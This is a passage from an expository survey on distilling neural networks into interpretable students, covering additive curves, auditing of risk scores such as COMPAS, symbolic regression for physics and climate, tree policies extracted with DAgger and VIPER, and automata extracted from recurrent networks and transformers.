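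Correlated variables cause a separate problem. In another bicycle experiment, Tan and colleagues doubled the rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18. They left the "feels-like" temperature alone, but its curve gained a bump too, because the two temperatures almost always move together. People therefore have to read the curves of correlated variables as a group.

The revised paper adds a study of 50 science or engineering PhD students or graduates who had taken a machine learning course. In its first stage, 24 participants saw either five curves or a tree four questions deep, both fitted to the bicycle network with the same five variables.

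| Result | Five curves | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked all five variables correctly | 45% | 0% |
| Mentioned rush hour when describing the effect of the hour | 42% | 0% |
| Noticed an error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Calculated the effect of a warmer day | 33% | 25% |
| Average time | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

The curves were better for seeing overall patterns but poor for exact calculation. When 14 other people saw models with only two variables, everyone with the tree correctly calculated the effect of a warmer day, compared with 14% of those with curves. All of these groups were very small.

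### Choosing which interactions to add

The standard program for choosing pairs, FAST, picks them greedily from the data. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use a tabular foundation model instead. Their method, TabDistill, works as follows:

1. Fit the foundation model TabPFN to the data.
2. For each record, mask different subsets of the variables and see how the network's output changes. From these changes, work out which combinations of two or three variables have the largest joint effects.
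3. Count how often each combination turns up across all records, and keep the most frequent ones.
4. Fit an additive model with those combinations to the true outcomes.

The network determines the model's terms but supplies none of the labels in step 4. This avoids copying the network's errors, and it suits a lender who wants an accurate replacement for the network better than a lender who wants a description of it.

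Jia and colleagues tested the method on 79 small data sets, each with fewer than 2,000 records and ten variables. They ranked nine ways of choosing interactions, seven of them variants of their own method. The main variant had an average rank of 3.52 on regression tasks and 3.05 on classification tasks, compared with 4.64 and 3.81 for FAST. Ranks don't measure the size of the improvements. There were evidently many ties, because the average rank across all nine methods was about 4.1 for regression and 3.3 for classification, and it would have been 5 without ties.

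In a separate comparison on regression tasks, Jia and colleagues gave four of the chosen interactions to two programs that fit additive models. TabPFN ranked first. EBM, which builds its curves from small trees, ranked ahead of XGBoost, but PyGAM ranked well behind it. The selection is also somewhat unstable. When Jia and colleagues chose eight interactions using 400 samples instead of 500, only 75% of the choices stayed the same (60% with FAST). A lender should therefore be careful about treating a selected interaction as a discovery about borrowers.

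### Comparing a score with real outcomes

Curves fitted to a network's labels can differ from curves fitted directly to outcomes, and the difference can reveal the network's errors. Tan and colleagues showed this with an artificial function that was a sum of curves. An additive model fitted directly to the data had an error of 0.02, while the network had an error of 0.14 and its student 0.12. The same kind of model could fit the function almost perfectly, so the distortions in the student's curves had to come from the network.

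*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana, Hooker and Lou, 2018) uses this comparison to audit secret risk scores. The auditor needs records that contain both the score and the eventual outcome, but doesn't need to query the model behind the score. The auditor fits one additive model to the scores and another to the outcomes, using the same variables, and compares the two models curve by curve.

Suppose one model predicts a lender's score and another predicts actual repayment. With both on the logit scale, being under 25 contributes −0.6 in the first model and −0.2 in the second. For an applicant who would otherwise have an 80% chance of repaying, −0.6 lowers that chance to 69%, while −0.2 lowers it to 77%. The score apparently overstates the risk of young applicants compared with their repayment record.

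This conclusion depends on the outcomes being a fair standard. A lender sees repayment only for the loans it granted, and records of reoffending usually depend on whom the police arrested. The score may also use information that the auditor lacks. If it penalizes short credit histories and the auditor has no data on them, the penalty will show up in the curve for age. Tan and her co-authors therefore proposed a statistical test for missing variables. They applied it to public data on COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, and found that the data probably lacked at least one important variable that the score uses.

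### Turning curves into code

A curve made from many small trees is easy to look at but awkward to write down or change. Ravina, Sterling and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code*, replace each curve with a few straight segments. Their teacher is already an additive model, so someone who starts with a deep network would first have to distil it into curves. The conversion has three steps:

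1. Calculate the curve's height for every record in the data.
2. Fit a line with a few bends to these heights by least squares, handling each curve separately.
3. Write the coordinates of the bends into a short program. Between two bends the program interpolates, and beyond the first and last it keeps the height constant.

Ravina and colleagues say that five or six points per curve are usually enough. Some variables use a logarithmic scale, and categorical variables use a lookup table. In their experiments, learning the segments directly from the data gave less accurate models than learning detailed curves first and then simplifying them.

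Each conversion can add mismatch. The root-mean-square difference between the code and the network is at most the difference between the network and the curves plus the difference between the curves and the code. If these are 0.92 and 0.05, the code differs from the network by at most 0.97.

One of their examples predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data in a single short function. Three of its curves are:

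| Variable | Value → contribution |
|---|---|
| Age | 18 → 3.13, 21 → 0.59, 46 → −0.72 |
| Prior offences | 0 → −0.84, 1 → −0.45, 38 → 2.15 |
| Length of stay in jail | 0 → −0.19, 3 → −0.04, 4 → 0.24 |

A reviewer can see at once that being 18 instead of 21 adds 2.54 to the total, almost as much as having 38 prior offences instead of one (2.59). A court might not want to use such a rule, even if the data supports it.

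The reviewer can then edit the numbers. Ravina and colleagues suggest capping the contribution of prior offences for policy reasons, or deleting a variable's contribution. They note that deleting a variable after training may work better than leaving it out from the start, because correlated variables would take over the effect of a variable that was left out. The bicycle experiment suggests that this only partly solves the problem. The curve for "feels-like" temperature already included part of the effect of temperature, and deleting the temperature curve would have left that part in place.

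## Equations as students

An equation can represent a product such as x₁ × x₂, which a sum of curves, one for each input, cannot. Equations are therefore natural students when the effect of one input depends on another, as with masses and distances in physics. The right equation can be hard to find, however. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form, such as a + bx, and the program finds only the numbers a and b. In *symbolic regression*, the program also searches for the form. The user supplies building blocks, such as addition, multiplication and the sine function, and the program looks for short combinations that fit the data.

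### How the search works

A program can store an equation as a tree. For 2x + 5, the top node is "+". One of its branches ends in the number 5, and the other leads to a "×" node that joins 2 and x. The equation's complexity is the number of nodes in the tree, here five, often with extra points added for operations such as sine.

Most programs then imitate natural selection. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, describe the steps of one called PySR:

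1. Create several separate populations of equations.
2. Pick a few equations from one population at random, usually two, and compare their accuracy and simplicity. The better one usually wins.
3. Copy the winner and alter the copy. A *mutation* changes, adds or removes a node, which might turn 2x + 5 into 2x × 5. A *crossover* swaps branches between two equations, so 2x + 5 and sin(x)/r might become 2x + sin(x) and 5/r.
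4. Accept or reject the altered copy, with a probability that depends on how good it is.
5. After a round of these contests, simplify the equations and adjust their constants to fit the data. Without this adjustment, an equation with the right form could lose because of a bad constant.
6. Occasionally move equations between populations.

As it runs, the program keeps a list of the best equation it has found at each level of complexity. The table below shows part of the list from an experiment on particles whose force on each other weakens with the square of the distance. It omits some of the simpler equations, as well as constants that are added to or multiply a whole expression. Here r is the distance between two particles, Δx and Δy are its horizontal and vertical parts, and m₂ is the mass of the particle exerting the force.

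| Complexity | Form of the equation | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx / r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂Δx / r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy) / r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

PySR recommends the equation with the highest score, which measures how much the error falls for each unit of added complexity:

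score = −ln(error / error of the next simpler equation) / (increase in complexity)

The winning equation has 18 nodes and the right form. The strength of an inverse-square force is proportional to 1/r², and its horizontal component is Δx/r times that strength, so the component is proportional to Δx/r³. The next equation adds a meaningless 0.06 to the mass and reduces the error by only 2%.

### Why a network in the middle helps

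The number of possible equations grows exponentially with the number of variables and operations. Suppose a system combines two unknown functions, a and b, in the form

y = a(b(x₁) + b(x₂) + b(x₃) + …)

If the functions a and b each have 1,000 candidate equations, a program given only x and y has to consider a million pairs. A network with one part for a and another for b can learn both functions from the same data. The program can then fit an equation to each part separately, considering only 2,000 candidates in total.

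This is possible because the trained network calculates b for every input, which provides labels that nobody has measured. The researcher has to record outputs from inside the network, so the method does not work on a model that returns only its final answer.

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) also tried symbolic regression without a network, using the raw data on six particles under an inverse-square force. The resulting equation for one particle's acceleration combined the positions of three particles in a meaningless way and fitted poorly.

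### Force laws from a graph network

Cranmer and colleagues used a *graph network* as the teacher, which suits systems of interacting objects. One part of the network takes two particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages for each particle, and a second part predicts the particle's acceleration from the total. The training data contained accelerations but no forces.

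The messages should nevertheless resemble forces. Let e₁ and e₂ be the messages from two neighbours, f₁ and f₂ the forces they exert, and φ the second part of the network. Leaving mass aside, a perfect network gives φ(e₁) = f₁ and φ(e₂) = f₂ when only one neighbour is present. When both are present, it gives

φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

So φ must be linear. If it is also invertible, each message is the force in different coordinates. This requires a message to have as many components as the force, which is two in a 2D simulation and three in a 3D one.

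The experiments support this argument. Cranmer and colleagues tried to recover four force laws, each in two and three dimensions, for eight cases in total. Symbolic regression succeeded in none of them when each message had 100 unrestricted components, in all eight when it had two or three components, and in six when it had 100 components with a penalty on large values. The unrestricted networks predicted accelerations about as well as those with two or three components, so the unreadability of their messages could not be predicted from their accuracy.

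The SymTorch software package automates this procedure. It records the inputs and outputs of any chosen part of a network, runs PySR on them, and can replace that part with the resulting equation. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer repeated the particle experiments in two dimensions and added a method that starts with 100 message components and gradually switches off those that vary least. This method recovered the right form for both remaining components under all four forces, although one equation contained a small spurious constant and another lacked a direction.

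The equations for the two forces that depend on mass omitted the mass of the particle being pulled. Newton's force depends on both masses, but the resulting acceleration depends only on the other particle's mass. Since the network only had to predict accelerations, its first part could calculate them directly, leaving almost nothing for its second part to compute. The equations correctly describe the network's messages but would be wrong as laws of force.

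### A new formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also applied their method to a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is. Their data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. Only one of the 100 message components in the trained network carried information, which made the search easy. The resulting formula for halo i is

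δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)
eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

Here δᵢ is the excess density, M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance to neighbour j, and the Cs are constants. The equation's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

The hand-made formula adds up the mass within 20 units of distance. The new one does something similar, because its fitted C₇ of about 20 makes a neighbour's weight drop abruptly with distance. A neighbour 10% nearer than the distance at which the weight is half its maximum gets 89% of the maximum, and one 10% farther gets 13%. So part of the improvement may come from fitting the cut-off distance to the data instead of fixing it at 20 units.

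Cranmer and colleagues took the form of this formula from the network but refitted its constants to the original data, because errors had built up over two rounds of approximation.

### Exact solutions from ten data points

In another experiment, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer used *physics-informed networks*, which are penalized during training for violating a known differential equation as well as for errors on the data. Each network was trained on only ten data points. They then used each network to label 5,000 new inputs and fitted an equation to the labels.

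| System | True solution | Equation from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | e^(−1.974t) sin(3.142x) | e^(−1.981t) sin(3.144x) |
| Wave on a string | sin(3.142x) cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | 1.005 e^(−2t) cos(19.90t − 0.10) | e^(−2.000t) cos(19.625t) |

Ten points alone would have given symbolic regression little basis for choosing between equations. The network filled the gaps with predictions consistent with the physics. But the researchers had specified the differential equation that the network had to satisfy, so the method found solutions to known laws and did not discover new laws.

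The oscillator's equation omits the shift of 0.10, and its frequency of 19.625 is 1.4% below the true value of 19.90. The two errors partly compensate for each other, since 19.625t equals 19.90t − 0.10 when t is about 0.36. The constant 19.625 is therefore misleading as an estimate of the true frequency, because it also reflects the missing shift.

### Equations for a chaotic system

The Lorenz system is a set of three short equations whose solutions are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow rapidly. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer simulated one long trajectory and combined its three variables into ten different mixtures. Their model had a linear layer that compressed the ten variables to three, a small network that predicted how fast those three change, and a linear layer that converted the result back to ten. They then replaced the small network with equations.

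On a later stretch of the same trajectory, the original network had a mean squared error of 8.18 and the equations 15.65. Retraining the linear layers around the equations reduced the equations' error to 12.66. But over 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the equations had a substantially lower average error than the network, before and after retraining. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer suggest that the network had learned piecemeal rules that suited its one training trajectory.

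The recovered equations predicted better than the network and trace the two-lobed shape typical of the Lorenz system, but they are not the true Lorenz equations, even in different linear coordinates. Two of the three contain cubic terms, such as x₁x₂². The Lorenz equations have only linear and quadratic terms, and a linear change of coordinates cannot introduce cubic ones.

### How a student can beat its teacher

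A student trained only on its teacher's labels can be more accurate than the teacher if its limited form prevents it from copying the teacher's errors.

Suppose the true function is x² and a network has learned to approximate it between 0 and 2. Many networks compute functions made of straight pieces, so suppose this one outputs x from 0 to 1 and 3x − 2 above 1. The table compares the network with two students, each with one constant fitted to the network's outputs between 0 and 2. The middle columns give root-mean-square differences over that range.

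| Model | Difference from network | Difference from truth | Prediction at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 0.18 | 10 |
| 1.07x² | 0.14 | 0.12 | 17.1 |
| 0.68(eˣ − 1) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 36.2 |
| Truth, x² | 0.18 | 0 | 16 |

The first student is closer to the truth than its teacher because a smooth curve cannot follow the network's straight pieces. Its advantage is much greater at x = 4, where the network continues in a straight line and the student continues to curve. The second student has the wrong form, and its prediction at x = 4 is more than twice the true value. But it is also more accurate than the network between 0 and 2, and it matches the network more closely than the first student does, so anyone who chose between the two students by fidelity would pick the wrong one.

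In the dark-matter study, Cranmer and colleagues held out the densest 20% of halos, trained a new network on the rest, and extracted a formula with the same form as the earlier one.

| Average error | Halos used in training | Hidden dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network did better than the formula on the kind of halo it had seen and much worse on the others. The formula's constants came from the same halos, so its form must account for the difference. But this is one split of one simulation, and a formula with the wrong form could have done worse than the network.

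### Good orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network that predicts orbits has learned gravity. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, using a limited number of true forces. This should have been easy for a network that already used Newton's law to predict orbits, but its force predictions were poor. Symbolic regression on five samples of these predictions gave five different equations, none of them Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple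 model that averages the most similar known cases. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But each of the five samples was a random selection of 1,000 predictions from the same set, made by the same network. A simpler explanation is that no short equation described the predictions, so the search returned a different poor fit each time. Either way, the equations describe how the network predicted forces after the extra training, not how it had predicted orbits.

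A network can predict orbits without calculating forces. Kepler knew that planets move in ellipses decades before Newton explained why, and a network that sees enough of an orbit can continue the ellipse. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the design of Vafa and colleagues' transformer encouraged this. The transformer had access to a long history of positions, and it sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins with no built-in indication of which bins were neighbours. It had learned their order only roughly, so it could not reliably calculate the distances that gravity depends on.

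Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead used the coordinates directly, added noise to the training histories, and limited the network to the most recent positions. Over a short time step Δt, physics gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network that receives only the last few positions has to compute the acceleration, which comes from the force. In the reported experiments, long histories led to ellipse-fitting and short ones to an internal representation of forces. As with the graph networks, the network's design determined whether it contained a law to find.

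An equation extracted from a network is therefore evidence about that network. Anyone who wants to use it as a law of nature has to test it against observations, preferably from conditions absent from the network's training data.

### Cloud cover

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are often 50 to 100 km wide, too coarse to show individual clouds. They need a formula for how much of each cell is cloudy. One existing formula, a simplified version of the Xu–Randall scheme, is

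cloud cover = RH^β × (1 − exp(−α(q_c + q_i))), up to a maximum of 1

RH is relative humidity, q_c and q_i are the amounts of cloud water and ice, and α and β are constants. A reader can confirm that cloud cover is zero when both amounts are zero, because exp(0) is 1. Checking the same property in a neural network would require many queries.

In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) used symbolic regression to find a better formula for cloud cover from a detailed simulation with a grid of about 2.5 km. Their equation has 11 adjustable constants and explains 94% of the variance, comparable to neural networks. After slight retuning, it also adapted better than the other leading schemes to a data set based more directly on weather observations.

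Grundner and colleagues fitted the equation to the simulation data, not to a network's outputs. They had plenty of data with little noise, and they reduced the number of variables before the search, so they did not need a teacher network.

### When a formula stops being readable

One of the equations that Tan, Soubki and Cranmer recovered for the Lorenz system is

rate of change of x₂ = (x₀ + 48.96 + 0.04x₁(x₁ + x₂) − x₂)(18.03 − 0.18x₀) − (11.46 − 0.86x₂)x₁ − 884.58

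The equation is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Its variables are arbitrary combinations of the original ones, so none has a name. The 884.58 matters less than it appears to, because it almost cancels 48.96 × 18.03, which is 882.7. The effect of x₁ depends on all three variables, so a reader cannot consider one variable at a time, as they could with a sum of curves.

Long formulas can also contain terms that reflect noise. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer used PySR to fit equations to a small language model's answers to sums of two three-digit numbers. The candidates included the correct equation, x₀ + x₁, but a longer one containing sin(x₁) and 1/(x₀ − 70.16) scored higher. The researchers interpret the extra terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. The terms might equally be fitting a few unrelated mistakes, and we cannot tell which from the formula alone.

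Local students have the same problem. SymTorch can fit an equation to a network near a single case, as LIME does with a weighted sum. In tests on eight data sets, the equations usually matched the network more closely than LIME did. For one applicant in a set of German credit records, the probability of one of the two classes was approximately

0.96 − 0.20x₁₅x₅₀ − 0.07(x₈ + (x₅₃ + x₄₇)(x₅₁ + x₃₅ + x₃₃))(x₁₅ + x₂₈)

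This equation uses nine of 61 variables. Even with their names filled in, a loan officer would struggle to explain it, and the applicant would struggle more. The list of equations at different levels of complexity partly helps, because the officer can choose a shorter one and see how much fidelity is lost.

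## Simple policies and automata from agents and sequence models

When a program steers a car or plays a game, each action affects the inputs that follow, whereas a lender's decision about one applicant does not change the next applicant's details. Researchers call such a program an *agent*, the situation it faces at each step a *state*, and the rule that picks its actions a *policy*. A student can learn a policy from the teacher's recorded states and actions, as a tree learns from labelled loans, but small disagreements with the teacher can do far more damage.

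A student that picks the teacher's action on 99% of steps has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without deviating, if its errors are independent. A deviation does little harm if the student recovers at once. But it can lead to a state the teacher never reached, such as having two wheels of the car on the grass. The student has no training data for that state, so its next action is likely to be wrong too.

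In the worst case, every step from the first error onwards is wrong. With an error rate of ε, the expected number of wrong steps out of T is then

T − Σₜ (1 − ε)ᵗ, with t running from 1 to T

| Error rate | Steps | Wrong steps if the student recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |

In the last two rows, doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the damage. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general limit. If the loss at each step is at most 1, a student with an error rate of ε on the states the teacher visits can increase the total loss over T steps by as much as T²ε, and on some problems the loss does grow that fast.

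### Labelling the states that the student reaches

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Let the teacher act, record its states and actions, and fit a student to them.
2. Let the student act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and fit a new student to the whole collection.
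5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, and keep the student that performs best in a separate test.

When the teacher is a neural network, step 3 is automatic. In one of Ross and colleagues' tests, the teacher was instead a person steering a kart around a track floating in space. Students trained only on the person's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help because they were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovery. With DAgger and one new lap per round, the student stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

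In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could simulate the game exactly. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a student trained on its moves often got stuck right up against one. DAgger added those stuck positions to the training data, along with the moves the teacher would use to escape them.

For suitable learning programs and enough rounds, DAgger comes with a guarantee:

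cost of student ≤ cost of teacher + uTε + a constant

ε is the lowest error rate that any permitted student achieves on the states from all the rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight after it. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If a single mistake ends the game, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the original limit. The student also has to handle more varied states than before, which may raise ε if the student is a small tree.

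### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger gives equal weight to every mismatch between the tree and the network. In the video game Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way hardly matters while the ball is on the far side of the screen, but it loses a point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. A small tree should use its few splits to choose correctly in states where a wrong move loses a point.

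Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built this idea into a program called VIPER. It uses the teacher's estimates of future reward. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on, and V(s) is the total when the teacher also picks the first action. The weight of a state is

weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) of any action a

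Suppose the best and worst actions are worth 5.00 and 4.98 points when the ball is far away, and 5.0 and 4.0 when it is close. The weights are the differences, 0.02 and 1.0. VIPER runs the same loop as DAgger, but before fitting each tree it resamples the collected states in proportion to their weights, so the second state is drawn 50 times as often as the first. If the teacher gives only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q.

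Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama also gave an example in which agreement with the teacher is a poor measure of performance. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with a large reward just below a square near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The teacher walks left and then steps down to the large reward. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher on only one square, but it walks past the reward and gets nothing. A student that always walks right collects nearly the maximum reward, even though it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere.

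The table shows the main results. A tree with n nodes, counting leaves, has (n − 1)/2 questions.

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong, against a wall | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The first three trees achieved the maximum possible reward in testing. In Atari Pong, the network used the screen images, but the tree used a few numbers that someone had to extract first, such as the ball's position and speed. VIPER's weighting made the trees much smaller. For a reward of 21, an ordinary DAgger tree needed 7,967 nodes, about ten times as many as VIPER's. For a reward of 20, the DAgger tree needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER's needed 127, a sixth of the number it needed for 21.

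VIPER's trees can still be too deep for a person to follow unaided, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. They are also larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes a way to shrink such trees after distillation by systematically removing parts of them. It displays the intermediate versions so a reader can follow how a complex policy becomes a simple one. Short trees still work mainly on problems with a few meaningful variables, whereas the half-cheetah tree has 4,878 questions.

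### What the proofs cover

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama chose trees mainly because they are easy to verify. *Formal verification* means proving that a property holds for every state in some range, whereas a test covers only the states that come up during it. A tree divides the possible states into regions and takes one fixed action in each. If the physics is also simple within each region, a standard program called a solver can search for a starting state that leads to failure, or prove that none exists.

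For simplified Pong, the goal was to prove that the paddle never misses the ball. A game can go on forever, so the proof shows that if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and moves at or above some minimum vertical speed, it returns to the upper half within 40 steps. The same argument then applies to each following 40 steps.

The first attempt at a proof failed. The extracted tree had played perfectly in testing, but the solver found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama found two repairs. One adds a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that situation. The other leaves the tree unchanged but makes the game slightly easier by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

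The results for the other tasks are narrower:

- **Keeping the pole up.** The solver proved that the pole stays above a set height for the first ten steps, starting from nearly upright. The proof uses a linear approximation of the physics.
- **Returning to balance.** Neither the network nor its tree had this property, known as stability. The researchers obtained a stable tree only by switching to a different teacher, a classical controller that calculates its actions from a model of the physics. That proof covers a very small range of starting states and also approximates the physics.
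- **Resisting small changes in Atari Pong.** For five states, they calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed. Each calculation took under three seconds. A verification tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states with a comparable network and had not finished the fifth after an hour. This property says nothing about playing well, since a policy that never moves the paddle has it too.

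None of these proofs applies to the original networks. In simplified Pong, the network did not make the mistake that the solver found in its tree, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it made others. The network may still lose even though the repaired tree never does, because the two can act differently in states that nobody tested. Extending the proof to the network would require proving that it behaves safely wherever it differs from the tree, which means verifying the network itself. Without that, the guarantee holds only if the tree controls the system.

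A tree with high fidelity can still differ from the network on important decisions. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* describes a fidelity test on 20,000 held-out decisions by cooperating agents. A tree could match 99.9% of them and still differ on 20, and the fidelity score counts a harmless difference the same as one that causes a collision.

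### Learning an automaton by asking questions

A *recurrent network* reads text or another sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its state vector, after each one. A *finite automaton* has a fixed number of states, and each symbol moves it from one state to another. The label on the last state determines whether it accepts or rejects the whole string. A person can trace a string through a small automaton on a diagram, so an automaton is a natural choice for an interpretable model trained to imitate a recurrent network.

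Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, builds an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. A *membership query* asks whether the teacher accepts a particular string. An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the teacher on all strings. If it doesn't, the teacher returns a *counterexample*, a string on which they differ.

L* has to work out which strings lead to the same state. It relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) summarizes. Two strings u and v can share a state if, for every continuation w, the teacher accepts both uw and vw or rejects both. An automaton exists for a language if this rule sorts all strings into finitely many groups, and the smallest automaton has one state per group.

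L* can learn, for example, the set of strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. It starts with the empty string, which has zero a's, and then tries adding each letter.

| String | Does the teacher accept it? | State |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | even (the start) |
| a | no | odd |
| b | yes | even |
| aa | yes | even |
| ab | no | odd |

The answer for "a" differs from the answer for the empty string, so "a" must lead to a new state. L* then queries the two extensions of "a", and each answer matches an existing state. L* now has a transition for each letter from each state. The letter "a" switches between even and odd, and "b" leaves the state unchanged. L* proposes this automaton in an equivalence query, and the teacher confirms it. The process takes five membership queries and one equivalence query.

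The example in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) is slightly harder, because the number of b's must be even as well. The teacher now rejects both "a" and "b", so L* at first assigns them to the same state and again proposes two states. That automaton rejects "bb", which the teacher accepts. This counterexample shows that "a" and "b" need separate states, because appending "b" to them gives "ab", which the teacher rejects, and "bb", which it accepts. L* adds this test to its table. A further counterexample, such as "aba", separates "a" from "ab" and produces the correct automaton with four states.

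Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed list of examples is computationally hard in general, but with both kinds of query, the running time of L* grows only polynomially with the number of states.

### The query that a network cannot answer

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a trained recurrent network as the teacher for L*. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries cannot be answered exactly this way, because each run covers only one string and there are infinitely many.

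One could compare the network and the proposed automaton on random strings, but this can easily miss rare differences. Weiss and colleagues instead built a second, rough automaton from the network's state vectors:

1. Divide the space of state vectors into regions, and treat each region as one state. At first there is a single region.
2. Starting from the empty string, follow the L* automaton and the rough automaton side by side, one symbol at a time.
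3. If they conflict, run the network on the strings in question. If the L* automaton is wrong, return the string as a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, split the region that caused the conflict and start again.
4. If no conflict remains, accept the L* automaton.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the network itself has classified the string. Acceptance means only that the two automata agree with each other, and both could differ from the network on some longer string.

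The method worked well on small languages, recovering the right automaton for all seven languages in a standard test set, each in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata and recovered the exact automaton for 36 of them. In one case, the method accepted a two-state automaton that was a poor match.

The rough automaton's advantage over random strings was clearest with balanced parentheses. Random strings are almost never balanced, so they rarely reveal that an automaton handles too few levels of nesting. L* reached two levels for one network and three for another with random strings, but eight for both with the rough automaton.

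The search also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network had correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. This would have been useful to an auditor looking for errors, even though the extraction itself failed. The last automaton it completed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings.

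### Automata from transformers

Transformers process all the symbols of a string together and have no state vector that they update after each symbol. In 2024, two research groups worked around this in different ways.

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer and then extracted an automaton from the recurrent network. They tried 16 small languages. On the 11 that the transformer had learned, the automaton matched it on 95% to 100% of test strings. On four of the other five, the automaton matched the transformer on 69% to 76%.

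The fifth was parity, an even-or-odd problem like the worked example. The transformer was right only half the time, but the automaton matched it on 99.6% of strings. It is hard to consider this a successful extraction, because the recurrent network between the transformer and the automaton had matched the transformer on only 49.9%.

When the transformer had learned the language badly, the automata could have around 30 states, although fewer than ten would have been enough. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer memorized long patterns, but some of the extra states may come from the recurrent network. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) object that the automaton describes this intermediate network, not the transformer.

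Adriaensen and Maene avoided the extra network by using the transformer's activity just before its output as the state vector. They extracted *Moore machines*, which are automata whose states can carry any label, not just "accept" or "reject". Their transformers had one layer and learned from strings of 32 symbols.

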